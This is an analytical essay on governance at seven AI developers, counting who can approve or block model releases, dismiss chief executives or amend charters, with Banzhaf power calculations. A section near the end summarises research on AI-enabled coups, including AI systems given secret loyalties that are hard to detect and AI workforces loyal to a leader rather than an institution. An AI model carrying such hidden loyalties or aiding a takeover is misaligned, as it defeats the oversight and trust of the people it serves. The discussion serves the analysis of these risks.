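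Three major proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would apply to research itself, which none of the 2026 interventions restricted directly.

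## Measuring how concentrated command is

Elon Musk, Liang Wenfeng and Mark Zuckerberg can each decide alone who runs their company, what it releases and what its charter contains. Alphabet's two founders can do the same if they agree. At OpenAI and Anthropic, at least six of the people now in office must agree to a new charter. The companies differ much less in how many people it takes to release a model. In ordinary cases, it takes about eight people in total to release a new model at all seven of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

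### Counting deciders and blockers

If a body has *n* members and needs *q* votes to act, its smallest deciding group (the fewest people who can commit it to a decision) has *q* people. Its smallest blocking group (the fewest who can stop it) has

*n* − *q* + 1.

On a board of seven where decisions need four votes, the smallest group that can make a decision and the smallest that can block one each have four people. If eight people vote and six must agree, three can block a decision. These counts assume that everyone attends and that ordinary Delaware rules apply where a company hasn't published its own. Managers usually approve releases without a vote, so for a release the deciding group is whoever can approve the model if no one else intervenes.

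The concentration of command also depends on how many votes and how much time it takes to remove the person in charge, because people who can't stop a decision may still be able to dismiss whoever made it.

**Dismissing the chief executive.** Three of OpenAI's eight non-employee directors can keep Sam Altman in his job, unless six of the Foundation's eleven directors replace one of the three. Protecting him permanently therefore takes six Foundation directors. At Anthropic, it takes four of the seven directors to either dismiss Dario Amodei or keep him, though three can keep him if a seat is empty.

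Six of Alphabet's ten directors can dismiss Sundar Pichai at a single meeting. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can remove him more slowly by replacing directors, and they could reinstate him the same way. Zuckerberg's directors could vote him out, but he could then replace them and take the job back. Musk's directors can't dismiss him without his consent, and nobody else at DeepSeek has the votes to remove Liang. Alibaba's board can presumably dismiss Eddie Wu, though the Alibaba Partnership, to which he belongs, nominates most of the directors.

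If someone with a right to object wants to hold a model back, one person can still approve its release at OpenAI (Altman or his delegate), Google (Koray Kavukcuoglu) and Meta (the Chief AI Officer). A majority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, as can Pichai at Google and Zuckerberg at Meta. Musk, Liang and Wu probably make the final decision at their own companies.

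The number of people needed to approve a release changes most at Anthropic. Two executives are normally enough, but the board and the trust must also approve if the case for release depends heavily on competitors. If the board and the trust each act by majority, the number rises from two to eight: Amodei, the Responsible Scaling Officer, three more directors and three trustees. Because only four trustees are in office and three must approve, two could block the release.

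Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's charter names the charitable mission as the company's public benefit goal. Amending the charter could therefore affect every later decision about safety. Six of the nine people who sit on both boards can approve an amendment for both the company and the Foundation. They would also need shareholders with roughly a quarter of the ordinary votes to vote with the Foundation. Five of the company's nine directors can block an amendment.

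Changing Anthropic's charter requires the agreement of four directors and four founders. Dario and Daniela Amodei belong to both groups, so six people can be enough. An amendment that harms the trust's special rights also needs three trustees, which raises the minimum to nine. At Alphabet, six directors including both founders can change the charter, or the two founders can do it after replacing directors who refuse. Musk, Zuckerberg and Liang can each outvote all the other shareholders in their companies and replace a reluctant board.

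### How often a vote changes the result

These counts show how few people can act, but not how much influence each has. The Banzhaf index measures influence by counting how often, across all possible combinations of votes, one voter's switch would change the result. A voter's index is their share of these cases.

The geneticist Lionel Penrose devised the measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to criticize the county board of Nassau County, New York. By his account, the board's six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and 16 votes were enough to win. Any two of the three largest members could reach 16 together, but none of them could reach it with only the three smallest members' votes. The three smallest members therefore had no influence, even though they held a sixth of the votes.

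A voter with 50.1% of the votes has an index of 100% in a simple majority vote, because no other voter can change the result by switching sides. Musk and Zuckerberg are in this position, and so is Founder LLC, the Anthropic founders' company, when shareholders vote on general matters. Each of the seven founders has an equal vote within Founder LLC, so each has one-seventh of the power there.

Alphabet is different because neither founder has a majority. Page has 27.4% of the votes, Brin 25.3% and outside shareholders 47.3%. If the outsiders all voted together, any two of the three could outvote the third, so each would have an index of one-third, even though the outsiders have nearly twice as many votes as Brin.

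Now take a board of seven that needs four votes to act. Three directors always vote as a bloc, and the other four vote independently:

1. The four independent directors can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways.
2. The bloc decides the result when one, two or three of them vote yes. That happens in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 cases. In the other two they are unanimous and win without the bloc.
3. An independent director is decisive only if exactly three of the other six votes are yes. Either the bloc votes yes and the other three independents vote no, or the reverse, which makes 2 cases.
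4. The total is 14 + (4 × 2) = 22, so the bloc has 14/22 of the power, or 64%, and each independent director has 2/22, or 9%.

If all seven directors voted independently, any three of them would have only 43% of the power between them.

Anthropic's board has the same proportions, since the founders' votes elect three directors and the trust elects four. If the founders' three always voted together and the trust's four voted independently, the founders' side would have 64% of the power despite having a minority of the seats. Anthropic hasn't published how its directors vote, so this pattern is an assumption. If the trust's four voted together instead, they would have the four votes they need, so their index would be 100% and the other three directors would have no power.

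An empty trust seat strengthens the founders' bloc. With three independent directors left and four votes still needed, the bloc's index rises to 70%. Under the tie-break rule that loops described before the public offering, a bloc of three that included Amodei would have had 100%, because he would have decided every 3–3 vote in which he had no conflict of interest.

The index gives every combination of votes equal weight, as if each director voted independently and at random. In practice, directors read the same papers, talk to each other and usually agree. The index also doesn't account for who has information, which Aghion and Tirole thought could matter more than the right to decide. It is most useful for showing how much the trust's majority depends on its four directors voting together.

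### Two rankings

The table ranks the developers from the most concentrated command (1) to the least (7). Each group of numbers shows the fewest people needed for a dismissal, a release and a charter change, in that order. Founders with a voting majority are assumed to have time to replace directors who resist. An asterisk marks thin evidence.

| Developer | Formal: fewest to decide | Formal: fewest to block | Formal rank | Practical: who usually settles a dispute | Practical rank |
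|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | 1, 1\*, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Musk | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1, 1\*, 1 | 1, 1\*, 1 | 2\* | Liang, unless Beijing objects\* | 2\* |
| Meta | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Zuckerberg | 3 |
| Google | 2, 1\*, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 4 | Pichai, with pressure from Brin | 5 |
| OpenAI | 6, 1, 6 plus shareholders | 3 (6 for good), committee majority, 5 | 5 (tie) | Altman, but the committee, attorneys general and staff have all had an effect | 7 |
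| Anthropic | 4, 2 (or 8), 6 (or 9) | 4, 1\* (or 2 trustees\*), 4 (or 2 trustees\*) | 5 (tie) | Amodei and the other founders\* | 6\* |
| Alibaba | Board majority\*, 1\*, board and shareholders | Half the board\*, 1\*, just over 5% of votes for the Partnership's rights | 7\* | Wu\* | 4\* |

On paper, SpaceX has the most concentrated command because its charter protects Musk's job as well as his votes. Liang's 99.7% of DeepSeek predates its October funding round, and an unpublished shareholders' agreement could limit him. OpenAI and Anthropic tie. OpenAI needs outside shareholders to change its charter, but its two boards share most of their members. Anthropic can change its charter without outside shareholders, but its founders and trustees are separate groups, and neither can easily replace the other.

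Alibaba's position differs the most between the two rankings, because its rules divide power among many people but nobody is known to have successfully resisted Wu when he took charge of Qwen. Outsiders know little about the company's internal arguments, so Alibaba could easily belong a place or two lower in the practical ranking.

OpenAI ranks as the least concentrated in practice, even though Altman completely defeated the directors who dismissed him. He won because hundreds of employees threatened to leave, so the episode is evidence of the staff's power as well as his. OpenAI is also the only one of the seven where a committee is known to have delayed models, and where state officials made managers abandon a plan for the whole company. Anthropic might deserve that rank instead if its trustees have had a similar influence in private, but there is no public evidence of it.

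### Testing the ranking

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that anyone judging a company's governance should imagine less agreeable successors to the people now in charge. He says such an arrangement "has to work for the long term" (quoted in Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

Control of SpaceX could stay just as concentrated without Musk, because his heirs can inherit his ten-vote shares. Control of Alphabet would become much less concentrated if Page or Brin died, since the survivor would eventually lose the founders' majority. At DeepSeek, it would depend on who took over Liang's stake and the partnerships he runs. OpenAI's formal rules would stay the same without Altman, but his successor might not have the staff's loyalty.

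Command of Anthropic would become more concentrated before it became less so, because fewer and fewer founders would control Founder LLC's votes until those votes lapsed. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Three trustees could then choose most of the board, with no founder majority to balance them.

A government official can join the blocking group overnight, as US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick did with his June 2026 letter to Anthropic. He could have sent a similar letter to any other American developer, so the smallest group that can block a release at any of them may be one official who doesn't work there.

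This test hardly changes the rankings for decisions to build something, because neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have chosen a developer's leaders or research. A government order makes the companies more alike in how easily someone can stop them, but not in who can set their direction.

Anthropic's employees are the only staff who appear in the formal columns, and they can vote on only a few limited matters. If staff refused to cooperate, it would matter most at OpenAI, where they have already forced a reversal. It might matter as much at Anthropic, but employees there have never tried it. It would probably matter least at xAI, where even the loss of Musk's co-founders changed no known decision. Google falls in between, since its employees have had one success and one failure over military work.

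### If AI systems replace the staff

Staff have leverage because a company can't work without them. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to countries, pointing out that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out policy. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled takeover.

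They describe three dangers. Leaders could make AI workforces loyal to themselves rather than to the institution. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that others would find hard to detect. A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves, including ones that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons development or cyberattacks.

The effect on a developer's staff is easy to sketch. If a fraction *s* of the staff refuse to work, and AI systems can do a fraction *a* of their work, the company loses

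*s*(1 − *a*)

of its labor. In November 2023 about 96% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter threatening to leave, and AI could do very little of their work, so the company stood to lose nearly everything. If AI could do 90% of the work, the same revolt would cost it less than a tenth of its labor. It would also do less to help a competitor, because much of the company's ability would stay behind in its models and computers.

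The formula wrongly treats all work as interchangeable. If only twenty engineers could keep the AI systems running, each would have far more leverage than each OpenAI employee had in 2023. But a chief executive could choose twenty people for their loyalty much more easily than 770, and could pay them enough to make leaving very expensive. Automation could therefore shrink the smallest blocking group among the staff while making that group less likely to block anything.

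AI systems might also refuse orders, if developers trained them to. Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against helping with a coup and make sure AI systems follow them. If the chief executive could order the systems retrained, their refusals would be a weaker check than human ones. Requiring rule changes to be approved by someone the chief executive couldn't dismiss would make the refusals more reliable.

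In Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails.

The practical ranking would then move closer to the formal one. SpaceX and Meta would change least, because their staff already have little power over the founders. OpenAI would become noticeably more concentrated, since it would lose the check that proved strongest in 2023. At OpenAI and Anthropic, more would depend on whether the Safety and Security Committee and the trust's directors were willing to use their powers, because they could no longer count on employees to object first or to warn them.

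### Is concentrated command bad in itself?

One argument for concentrating command is speed, since every body that has to approve a decision adds delay. Fried told Gioino that needing the agreement of Anthropic's trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Concentration also makes it clear who is responsible, as Musk would be if he released a dangerous model. And a founder with secure votes can ignore investors who want quick profits, which Popular AI says could protect long-term research.

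Investors in technology companies whose founders hold extra votes have often done well. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that shares in American technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence about AI safety, because shareholders' returns don't measure harm to other people. It also may not show that founder control raised the returns, since the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes.

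When control is divided, a board can also help bring about the opposite of what it wants. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board refused to renew the agreement with the brand's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value in the following months, and in 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he kept his job.

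These cases don't establish that founders should be left to decide. By Gioino's count, only three companies have ever had guardians who could override investors for the sake of a mission, and Anthropic's haven't faced a public test. The guardians at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's could start a fight but couldn't win it, so their failures may show only that weak checks are dangerous. Fried's own complaint about Ben & Jerry's directors, that they could do whatever they wanted and nobody could easily remove them, is at least as true of Musk.

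Critics of concentration fear both mistakes and abuse. A leader who can replace every objector will hear fewer objections, and may not learn about a mistake until the public does. Davidson and colleagues worry more about abuse, because a leader who no longer depends on other people has less reason to treat them well. Altman expressed a related fear in an interview, that a handful of companies or people will control AI and leave everyone else without a say. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took part of the interview as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, since Altman also complained about people who would trade liberty for safety. Altman has an obvious interest in warning about concentrated control, but the warning also applies to his own company.

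Much of the disagreement comes from treating deciding and blocking as the same thing. A company can let one person approve most decisions quickly and still let a few independent people stop the ones it can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights. The case for a small, independent blocking group is strong for these decisions, because the company can't recall published weights, while wrongly delaying a release loses it money and perhaps its lead over competitors. Such a group will sometimes stop a model that would have done no harm.

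For most other decisions, the argument for concentrated command is stronger. A company doesn't need a committee to set a product's price or hire a researcher, and people with a veto over everything could use it to bargain for things unrelated to safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having a veto limited to dangerous decisions, though most of the Foundation directors behind it also sit on the company's board. The founders of Meta and SpaceX could replace any comparable body at their companies.
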